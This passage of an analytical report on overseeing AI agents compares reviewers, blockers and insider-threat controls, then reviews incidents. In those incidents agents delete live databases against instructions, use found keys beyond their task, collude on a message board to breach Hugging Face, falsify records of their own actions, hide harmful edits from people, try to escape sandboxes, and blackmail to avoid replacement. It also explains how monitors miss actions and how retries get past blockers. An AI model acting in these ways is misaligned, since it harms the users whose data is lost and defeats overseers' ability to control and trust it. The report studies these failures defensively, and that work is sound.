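The automated reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, and the humans caught only 6 of them. Requiring both to approve would therefore still have let 110 through, so adding human approval helps very little if the human has stopped reading the commands.

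Human reviewers look much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.

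The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Based on Yan's counts, the first group seems to have blocked about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The two experiments don't really conflict. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and the requests described the action in ordinary language. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among dozens of routine ones.

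Yan's result gives reason to doubt that security-style rules will fix the problem of tired reviewers. A rule works like an access matrix only if the person setting it is willing to write "never", but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133.

Review can also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that requests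 should preview an action's effects, and hypothesises that this would improve decisions, which future studies would need to test.

Tired reviewers' decisions would also be poor training data for a blocker. Saunders and his co-author were motivated and oversaw the agent for only a few hours, but their errors still left a gap that the agent found. If a company trained a blocker on approvals like those of Anthropic's testers, 86% of the dangerous examples would be labeled "safe". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

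### Beyond games

The rates from the Atari study shouldn't be applied to coding agents, but some of the mechanisms behind them probably can be, because they don't depend on the game. Any agent that learns from reward while a fallible blocker watches it is under pressure to find the blocker's mistakes. Any blocker that learns from examples takes more work to train as the examples get rarer.

The games were easy to oversee, though, because the overseer could see the danger on the screen and still had time to prevent it. Even in Pong this isn't always true. Saunders and colleagues note that when a player loses a point, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A coding agent's errors can be similar. When it runs the command that deletes the orders, the real mistake may be a setting it changed an hour earlier, which a reviewer who looks at one command at a time had no reason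 to object to.

The Atari agent also couldn't affect its blocker, because its moves affected only the game. In the *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says the method could still work with the overseer inside the agent's environment, as long as the overseer can block any action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with their communication channel. This condition is close to the tamper-proofing that Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor.

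The kind of search that beat the first Road Runner blocker requires training, so developers should expect it when they train an agent with a blocker switched on, but not when they add a blocker to a finished agent whose network no longer changes. A finished language model can still try again within a single task, however, and unlike the Atari agent, it can reason about why an attempt failed. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user. A limit of this kind is necessary because if a reviewer misses 17% of overreaching actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

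## What is known about human insiders, and how far it applies to AI agents

Least privilege doesn't help much when someone misuses access that their job requires. Organisations have long had this problem with their own staff, and they deal with it by combining several imperfect safeguards.

Kelly, the retired FBI agent, divides the work into what happens before, during and after a betrayal. Before hiring, investigators check that an applicant is competent and has no criminal record or problem with drugs. For a US security clearance, which about four million people hold, they may examine the applicant's life back to age eighteen and interview neighbours. Vetting continues after hiring, because a loyal employee can later run into debt or come to resent the organisation.

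During employment, the organisation limits what each person can see, requires a colleague to approve sensitive actions, and watches for odd behaviour. After Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, the US government set out to give every agency with classified information an insider-threat programme, a small team that assumes a traitor is already there and tries to find them. Edward Snowden's much larger leak happened during this reform. Kelly thinks the team should be somewhat independent of the security department, as an audit committee is independent of the managers it checks.

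Helpful colleagues can undermine these controls. Shlegeris, who was interviewing Kelly, pointed out that Snowden had asked co-workers for their passwords, saying he needed them for his job. Kelly replied that a password alone would no longer be enough, because systems now require a second proof of identity.

When an organisation suspects someone, it can take away their access while it investigates. The FBI moved Robert Hanssen, a mole within the bureau, to a job without sensitive information before arresting him. Kelly also wants plans for keeping an organisation running after an attack, because he expects controls to fail at some point.

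Shlegeris asked Kelly how much effort goes into vetting compared with monitoring, hoping the answer would suggest how AI companies should divide their effort between alignment and control, but Kelly didn't know.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, apply this experience to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could cause harm, and say the same definition covers an AI system. An earlier version of their article, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), matches measures for humans with measures for AI. Access controls, monitoring and investigation carry over almost unchanged, but vetting has only loose equivalents, such as testing the system before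 deployment and looking at its training data.

The match shows that organisations could apply similar measures to human insiders and AI agents, but not that the measures would work equally well on both. Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence for many of these measures is limited even with humans.

### What the case records show

CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected insider cases since 2001. The collection started with 150 cases and had grown to over 3,000 by the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. It includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

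The most common insider crimes are fraud, theft of trade secrets and sabotage. Some insiders act for themselves, but according to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), outsiders, including criminal groups and foreign governments, recruited many of the insiders who stole or altered information.

CERT records job loss more often than any other stress, with dismissal in 375 incidents and resignation in 245, compared with 33 for new financial problems. Among the warning signs, going to work for a competitor appears in 89 incidents, disgruntlement in 57 and suspicious foreign travel in 55. Saboteurs most often changed important data (135 incidents) or deleted it (91), and planted malicious code in only 42 incidents.

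These counts are of little use in deciding whom to suspect, because they don't include the people who lost their jobs and did no harm. Martin and Mercer say practitioners are still struggling to find reliable predictors.

Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms if hostile employees are rare. Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 99% of hostile employees and 1% of loyal ones. Among 100,000 employees, it flags 99 of the 100 who are hostile and 999 of the 99,900 who are loyal. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real, so an alarm alone is a poor reason to fire somebody. It is still a good reason to investigate them. If investigators apply a second, independent check of the same accuracy to everyone flagged, about 91% of the people flagged by both are hostile.

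The share of harm that comes from negligence is harder to establish. In a 2017 survey that CERT helped to conduct, the most common insider incident was the unintentional exposure of private or sensitive information. But the survey ranked incidents by frequency, and a hundred misdirected emails may do less damage than one stolen database. CERT's collection doesn't show this share either, because honest mistakes seldom lead to convictions.

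The answer also depends on how insiders are defined. Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) covers 6,803 incidents at 278 organisations and counts careless staff, malicious staff and people who steal credentials. Under the definitions used here, people who steal credentials are outsiders. Every organisation in the study had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so the study can't show how common such incidents are in general.

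CERT's 2018 guide claims that its practices would have prevented or detected the attacks in its collection. This is weaker evidence for the practices than it seems, because somebody had already detected every one of those attacks. The next edition says, more cautiously, that no organisation can stop all insiders.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour, so better technology might not help much. An organisation that ignores warnings about an employee could ignore warnings about an AI agent too.

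### Outsiders, insiders and agents

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris contrasts outsiders, such as Facebook's users, with insiders, such as its engineers. Facebook defends against its users with fixed, automatic limits. It has fewer engineers than users, and other people check the engineers' work. Engineers also can't keep probing for weaknesses, because the company may fire them or have them arrested the first time it catches them.

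Shlegeris says the two approaches are ends of a spectrum. Companies also employ people to look for hackers who get past the automatic limits, and they give engineers tools that allow only certain safe operations. One commenter added that the most damaging outsiders are often those who steal an insider's credentials, which is why security staff plan as if somebody has already broken in.

AI agents may present the difficulties of both engineers, who have wide access, and users, who are numerous. Suppose 10,000 agents each run 100 sensitive commands a day, and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. The company would need about 350 people working eight-hour shifts to approve them all.

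The weakest part of this argument is the claim that agents need wide access. One commenter guessed that a company could get 80% of the benefit with 20% of the access. Another expected companies to prefer one agent with broad permissions over several with narrow ones, because it would be cheaper and probably work better. A third replied that human developers would also work faster with full access to the live database, yet most companies don't give it to them. That is a good reply, although Anthropic's recent decisions to give Claude more access suggest that companies are tempted to give agents wide access.

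### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* (2025), by Shlegeris and Julian Stastny, compares disloyal employees of an AI company with AI systems that scheme against it. They tentatively estimate an 80% chance that spies will appear before AI makes human workers obsolete, and a 25% chance that schemers will. They would worry more about the schemers if both appeared, partly because copies of one model might all be scheming together.

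**Shared flaws.** Sign-off by a second person works well because people differ. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, the chance that both miss one is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If their errors are independent, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the reviewers are two copies of a model with the same blind spot, the second misses everything the first missed, and the result is 0.1 × 1, or 10%. Ten more copies wouldn't improve it. (The figures are an illustration, and real copies may differ somewhat if they see different information.)

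Those reviewers are honest but fallible, whereas hostile copies of a model might also cover for each other. Shlegeris and Stastny think it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. If 10% were, a randomly chosen reviewer would still be loyal nine times out of ten. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the copy reviewing its work may well be scheming too. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay compared this to your accountant and your electrician sharing a brain, which would make it much easier for them to agree on a plan to rob you than it is for two separate people.

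Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different companies could check each other. This should help with blind spots that come from one company's training, but models from different companies can still share weaknesses, so the miss rate would probably be between 1% and 10%.

**Deterrence.** Employees can lose their salaries, reputations and freedom. An agent may not remember its last task, and it is unclear whether anything a company does to it counts as punishment. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as a sanction, but they discuss deterring outsiders from trying to recruit an AI system, not deterring the system itself.

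The earlier version of the article says that an AI system is unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner is about to retire it. The published version, seven months later, mentions a test in which a model chose to blackmail its user rather than accept its replacement. The article calls the test contrived, so the result isn't strong evidence about ordinary use. But if it carried over, the threat of dismissal could cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Dismissal is also the most common stress in CERT's human cases.

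Dismissal is also a less precise remedy for AI agents than for employees. A company with 100 developers can fire one and lose 1% of its developers. If one of 100 identical agents does something bad, any change to the model affects all 100. Shlegeris told Kelly that this situation might resemble discovering that a whole department is compromised.

**Observability.** Employees can meet accomplices and read whatever they like outside work, but a company can record everything an AI agent reads and writes, and choose what information it receives. Shlegeris and Stastny count this as one of the main advantages defenders have over schemers.

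Even a complete record of an AI agent's activity doesn't guarantee that we understand it. Martin and Mercer warn that a model's written reasoning isn't a literal account of how it reached its answer, although they add that people's explanations of their own behavior can be unreliable too. We at least have a decent idea of what people can do, whereas an AI system may have abilities that its developers haven't discovered.

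The number of actions is another difficulty. The detector in the earlier illustration assessed each employee once, but a monitor for agents assesses each action. If 10 of a million actions are harmful and the monitor is as accurate as that detector, it will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which about 10 will be real.

**Repeated testing.** Kelly says investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion before running a sting on an employee, because of the cost and the rules against entrapment. Fake phishing emails are an accepted exception. An AI system has no constitutional rights, and its developers can erase its memory and test it again. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of tests, 500 independent tests have a 99% chance of catching it at least once, provided it can't tell the tests from real work.

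Catching an AI system is also more informative than catching a spy. Other spies remain hidden after one is caught, but developers can run further experiments on a caught model and learn something about every copy of it.

Most known human insiders turned hostile after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, so a clean record at the start is only partly reassuring. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that AI systems' motivations may also change during deployment. The tests would therefore have to continue after the company deploys the agent.

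**Speed.** One commenter noted that requiring a second signature slows employees down, and that they risk embarrassment if they ask a colleague to approve something foolish. Agents act quickly and face no such embarrassment. An investigation that begins the next morning might catch an embezzler in time, but it would be too late to stop an agent that deletes a company's data in minutes.

The same commenter also said that an agent can ask for permission to read particular rows of a database, and then ask again for the next ones, with little delay. A person who had to do that a thousand times would quit. So companies could give agents narrower access than they give employees, provided an automatic system can decide most of the requests.

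### Tools and accidents

The commenter who called AI a tool objected to treating it as an employee at all. Martin and Mercer partly agree, saying that misleading output from a language model doesn't show an intent to deceive, because these models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense.

A company can be at risk even if that question remains unsettled. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model received a tip about a company, traded on it despite knowing that its management disapproved, and repeatedly hid its reason from its manager. The manager received a false explanation, whether or not the model intended anything. The comparison with human insiders requires only that an agent can pursue a goal its overseers would reject and behave in ways that conceal it.

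The objection is stronger against borrowing the psychology of human insiders. AI agents don't have gambling debts or failing marriages, and there is no reason to expect them to show the warning signs that vetting looks for in people. CERT's 2018 guide also recommends treating staff well to reduce misconduct. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model in its prompt that it is a happy and loyal employee might make it more trustworthy. If this worked, it would be alignment, because it would change what the model attempts.

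Another commenter thought an aligned AI system would be easier to control than a person, because it wouldn't plug in a USB stick it found in the car park. But an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page makes much the same mistake, and control is for cases where nobody can be sure the system is aligned.

The other objection is that accidents far outnumber malice. The 2017 survey provides some evidence for this, and Kelly says most minor security violations come from people trying to get their work done. Comparing agents to spies could therefore lead a company to spend its money on a rare problem and neglect more common ones, such as agents deleting files by mistake.

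Many of the same measures work against both, though. A commenter noted that technology companies guard their live databases mostly because a junior developer could do terrible damage with one mistaken command. The commenter who raised the objection about accidents similarly concluded that companies shouldn't give AI agents the privileges of human insiders.

The frequency of known incidents is also a poor measure of the danger from malice, because malicious insiders try to avoid detection. Martin and Mercer say that organisations consistently underestimate insider activity for this reason. The argument can't show how many hidden insiders there are, since it could be made even if there were none. But a monitor designed for accidents may be inadequate, because a deceptive agent may make its work look normal instead of leaving its mistakes where somebody can find them, as a clumsy agent does.

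In a test that Anthropic describes, one model secretly altered the work it had been given and disclosed this only when asked directly, while several others made unauthorised changes but disclosed them.

### What the insider model predicts about deployed agents

If AI agents behave like human insiders, we would expect them to misuse the access they have rather than break through a barrier. Successfully concealed misuse goes unreported, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence against this prediction, but the incidents that do come to light can still test it.

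1. In more than half of the incidents in which an agent does serious harm, it will have used access that its job required. Harm through an unnecessary permission, or through a limit the agent got around, counts against this. The computer security texts predict the opposite.

2. In more than half of the incidents, the agent will have concealed what it did, for example with a false report or an altered record. An incident counts against this if the agent acted openly, or described its action accurately before anyone confronted it.

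3. The misuse will usually continue over several tasks or sessions before anybody notices. A single burst of damage within one task counts against this. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that harm can build up from actions that are each authorised, and found no benchmark that tests for threats developing across sessions. Real incidents may therefore be better evidence than existing tests.

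4. The culprit will usually act alone or with a few accomplices, while most agents doing similar work behave properly. If many copies of a model misuse their access in the same way, this prediction fails, and the human comparison will have understated the danger from shared flaws.

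## What the failures of deployed agents show

Safe reinforcement learning, computer security and the record of human insiders each suggest how AI agents will do harm. By October 2026 companies and users had reported enough incidents to check those predictions. It is easy to read a favourite theory into an incident once we know how it ended, so it helps to ask the same five questions about every case:

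1. Could a competent reviewer have recognised the harmful action just before the agent took it?
2. Did the agent's permissions allow the action?
3. Did an outsider steer the agent?
4. Did the agent conceal anything?
5. Does reward-seeking explain the action, meaning a habit of pursuing a high score that training has strengthened?

If the agent's permissions allowed the action, it also matters whether the task required those permissions. The task usually won't have required them if the security texts are right, but usually will have if the comparison with human insiders holds.

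Deployed agents need to be considered separately from agents under test. Developers often switch off safeguards for tests and set tasks much harder than ordinary work, so tests are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they misbehave in deployment.

### Deletions in everyday use

In 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. During a code freeze, when no changes are allowed, the agent wiped the live database, destroying more than 1,200 records. Lemkin had told it 11 times not to make changes. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, the agent had concluded that re-creating the tables was the cleanest fix.

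Safe RL leads us to expect that an agent does harm because it lacks or misreads some fact, but this agent had received the freeze instruction 11 times. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A reviewer who knew about the freeze would have refused the command.

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus in Cursor, a code editor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database and its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, which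 is mainly about a later case, adds that the PocketOS agent had hit a barrier and decided its only option was to delete a storage volume.

These accounts are second-hand and disagree about details. Smith says the key was for Amazon's cloud, while Tom's Hardware says the volume was at Railway, a different hosting company. Mallett says Anthropic operates Cursor, which it doesn't. None establishes whether the agent knew that the volume held live data. Either way, nobody had given it that key for its task, and it got past the barrier with authority that belonged to something else, which is the kind of route the security texts predict. The backups were also within the agent's reach, which defeats much of their purpose.

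An engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) asked Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro had roughly the permissions of a human operator. It decided the best fix was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's Chinese regions, @IT reports. Kiro chose a drastic repair that no sensible engineer would have approved, and, as with Replit, the agent doesn't seem to have confused the live system with a test copy.

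Other agents simply made mistakes. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and the backups saved only part of the data. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project, and it ran a delete command that covered the user's entire home directory, including stored passwords.

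William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox.

These three mistakes look like the accidents studied in safe RL, but each agent also had a permission that its task didn't require. An agent that needs a test database shouldn't be able to destroy the live one. The same deletion can therefore support predictions from both safe RL and computer security, so it provides little evidence about which is the better guide. Tom's Hardware also suggests that misplaced initiative, as in the Replit and AWS cases, is more typical of these deletions than outright error.

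These agents also generally did not behave like disloyal employees, who rarely report their own wrongdoing. Claude itself reported the damage in the Baude and Opus 5 cases, and the PocketOS agent apologized.

The loss of a Swedish television season should probably not be counted as an agent failure for now. In autumn 2026, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the season's finished edit. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human factors and a failed backup system, though it didn't entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

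### Instructions from strangers

Unlike the cases so far, prompt injection involves someone attacking the agent's user. The security company Kaspersky reported that an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider. In an attack on Nx, a tool for managing large code projects, attackers used malicious code to instruct developers' own agents to look for access tokens and leak them.

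Like Hardy's compiler, these agents were confused deputies that used their owners' authority to do what a stranger asked. The models of safe RL do not include such a stranger. If an agent's not knowing that its instructions came from an attacker counted as a missing fact, almost any successful deception would support safe RL, and the prediction would rule out very little.

The remedy from safe RL could still have worked. A reviewer or blocker that saw an agent about to send a private key to a stranger should stop it, even without knowing that someone had tampered with the agent's email.

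### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

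The behaviour had started in May, during training. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking whether anybody had it, in a shared internal service that agents used to download software. Others found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, this first message board involved no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the service. By the end of May some agents had also reached the internet through the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, but agents found new weaknesses, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

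This service was the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. It was also a confused deputy, because it used its own internet access on behalf of agents that had none. The agents needed to download packages, but their tasks didn't require leaving notes where other agents would find them. Someone who knew only the classic security texts would have been suspicious of this service before any agent used it.

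Those texts don't explain why the agents went to so much trouble. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood investigated this at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

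Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. This corrects an earlier account in Fortune (2026), in which the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact check how the agents obtained flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

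Reward-seeking explains this much better than ignorance or malice. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. The Road Runner agent had also learned its trick by being rewarded for it. Safe RL explains fairly well how the agents learned to cheat, and computer security explains fairly well how the cheating led to a breach.

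But safe RL also predicts that harm mostly comes from ignorance, and these agents weren't ignorant. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and tended to help their peers. One agent paused because it had no permission to harm a real system, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

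If AI agents behaved like human insiders, a culprit would act alone or with a few accomplices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. If nine in ten employees who heard about a planned theft took part, we would have to conclude that the company's hiring was at fault, not just a few employees. Shlegeris and Stastny described this danger of shared flaws.

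The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a falsified record misleads anyone who reads it, including someone who later investigates the incident.

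OpenAI hadn't applied the instructions, automatic reviewers and monitors that it uses elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test it built afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards and already knew what to look for, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

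People also ignored alarms. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. More alarms wouldn't have helped much if staff had responded to each in the same way.

The investigation has limits too. The three researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI set the terms and restricted them mostly to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that Sol's analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model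 that OpenAI never intended to release, but the others ran on Sol, which the public can use.

### Tests left open to the internet

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged that models under test got into real systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. The environments lacked network isolation, so the models didn't have to break out of them.

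In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside firm that tests models, made the mistake. The model exploited a weakness in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explains that Irregular had also mistakenly given internet access to Anthropic's models, which got into the production infrastructure of three organisations.

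These cases are hard for a blocker to judge. In a hacking test, breaking into a computer is the task. The same action is harmless against a practice target and probably a crime against a real company, so a reviewer would have to know who owned the target. The agent might not have known either. If it thought the company was part of the exercise, it lacked the fact that made its action dangerous, as safe RL predicts. If it knew the company was not part of the exercise, the case counts against safe RL. The reports don't establish which it believed.

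The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the classifiers that block malicious activity. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

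In one run, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project. When somebody objected, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless, according to Transformer. This is the clearest case of an agent deceiving people, not just a scorer. But AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid such methods, the tasks were nearly impossible, and the monitoring wasn't designed to track the test in real time. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

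OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents breached an Australian government website. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* mentions the breach but doesn't establish whether the agent was deployed or being tested, so the breach isn't in the table.

| Case | Recognisable when taken? | Within the agent's permissions? | Outsider involved? | Concealment? | Reward-seeking? |
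|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In use** | | | | | |
| Replit database | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Possibly |
| Home directory | Yes | Yes | No | None reported | Unlikely |
| AWS cost tool | Yes | Yes | No | None reported | Possibly |
| PocketOS | Probably | Only with a key it found | No | None reported | Possibly |
| Opus 5 database | If the reviewer knew it was live | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Baude's notes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
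| OpenClaw email | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | Unlikely |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | Unlikely |
| **Under test** | | | | | |
| Hugging Face | Mostly | At first, then no | No | Yes, from the scorer | Yes |
| Anthropic | If the reviewer knew the target was real | Internet access by mistake | No | Unclear | Possibly |
| Meta | If the reviewer knew the target was real | Internet access by mistake | No | Unclear | Possibly |
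| Google | Unclear | Internet access by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI | Mostly | Internet access on purpose | No | Yes, from people | Possibly |

"Possibly" appears so often in the last column because nobody outside the companies can see how training shaped these agents. An agent in everyday use isn't being scored, but it may still behave in ways that earned high scores in training.

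### How the predictions fared

In all eight everyday cases, the agent used access that its task didn't require. This supports the security texts and contradicts the comparison with human insiders. But excessive access is easy to find in hindsight, because permission to delete something looks excessive once an agent has deleted it. Baude's case is borderline, because Claude needed to change his notes and many systems don't separate permission to change a file from permission to delete it.

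The security texts also predict that when somebody had forbidden the harmful action, usually nothing outside the model enforced the ban. The Replit freeze fits this prediction, as does the PocketOS case, where the agent bypassed safety instructions, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. At Hugging Face, however, the agents got around network restrictions that OpenAI did enforce.

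ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* describes another counterexample, in which an OpenAI agent published a secret access key in a form meant to evade security controls. An even split would refute the prediction in a larger sample, but there are only two cases on each side. The OpenAI case also suggests that an agent can defeat a check that examines its action, not just find a route the check doesn't cover.

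Safe RL predicts that in more than half of serious incidents, the agent lacked or misread an important fact. Three of the eight everyday cases look like this. Counting the two prompt injections would make five, but that stretches the prediction. The Replit and AWS agents seem to have known enough but judged badly, and the PocketOS case could be ignorance or bad judgment. The Hugging Face agents clearly knew they were out of bounds.

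Safe RL also predicts that an agent will usually give up, ask for help or try again when a check stops it. The PocketOS and Hugging Face agents did none of these. But incident reports are a poor test of what agents usually do, because they leave out the agents that stop and ask for help.

A failure rate is more informative than individual incidents. The Free Press Journal, citing Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't otherwise complete the task. It apparently didn't try in the other 98.5%, which supports the prediction. A company with a million such runs would still face about 15,000 attempts. At Hugging Face, the agents' training had rewarded workarounds, so that case may fall under the exception that safe RL allows for.

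In most of the everyday cases, a competent reviewer who saw the action and the state of the system would have refused it. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. This is the result that most favors safe RL. But the reviewer has to know facts such as which database is live or who owns a server, and a permission prompt often leaves them out.

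**Insider behaviour.** If agents behaved like human insiders, they would conceal their misuse and continue it for a long time before anybody noticed. The everyday deletions were mostly single bursts of damage that were obvious soon afterwards. But agents did conceal things at Hugging Face and AISI, and OpenAI's agents had been misusing the shared service for about two months. The comparison with insiders therefore fits the most capable agents under the hardest tests better than agents at work. The everyday cases can't rule out hidden misuse, though, because an agent that concealed it successfully wouldn't be on this list.

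### What the counts add

A dozen well-known incidents aren't a representative sample, so counts would be useful. The largest published count is by Cyera, a company that sells data security software. It reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* identifies 188 cases of damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's summary, 137 cases involved real damage, 65 of them because an agent deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and ran dangerous commands without asking.

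If the 188 are part of the 344, then about 55% of the company cases involved no attacker. That split would be too even to justify planning only for accidents or only for attacks.

Cyera estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This estimate agrees with the safe RL prediction about reviewers, but it assumes that people read what they confirm, and most of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't. Confirmation might work better if agents asked for it only before irreversible actions, because people would have fewer requests to read.

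Docker, whose software isolates programs from each other, analysed major incidents with coding agents between October 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them into six categories, as @IT reports. The categories cover problems such as agents that inherit all of a user's file permissions or cloud credentials, and agents that obey hidden instructions. Nearly all concern access, which Docker's products restrict. The academic classification of mishandled files instead covers how review failed. Both classifications are useful, but their results depend a lot on what their creators set out to sort.

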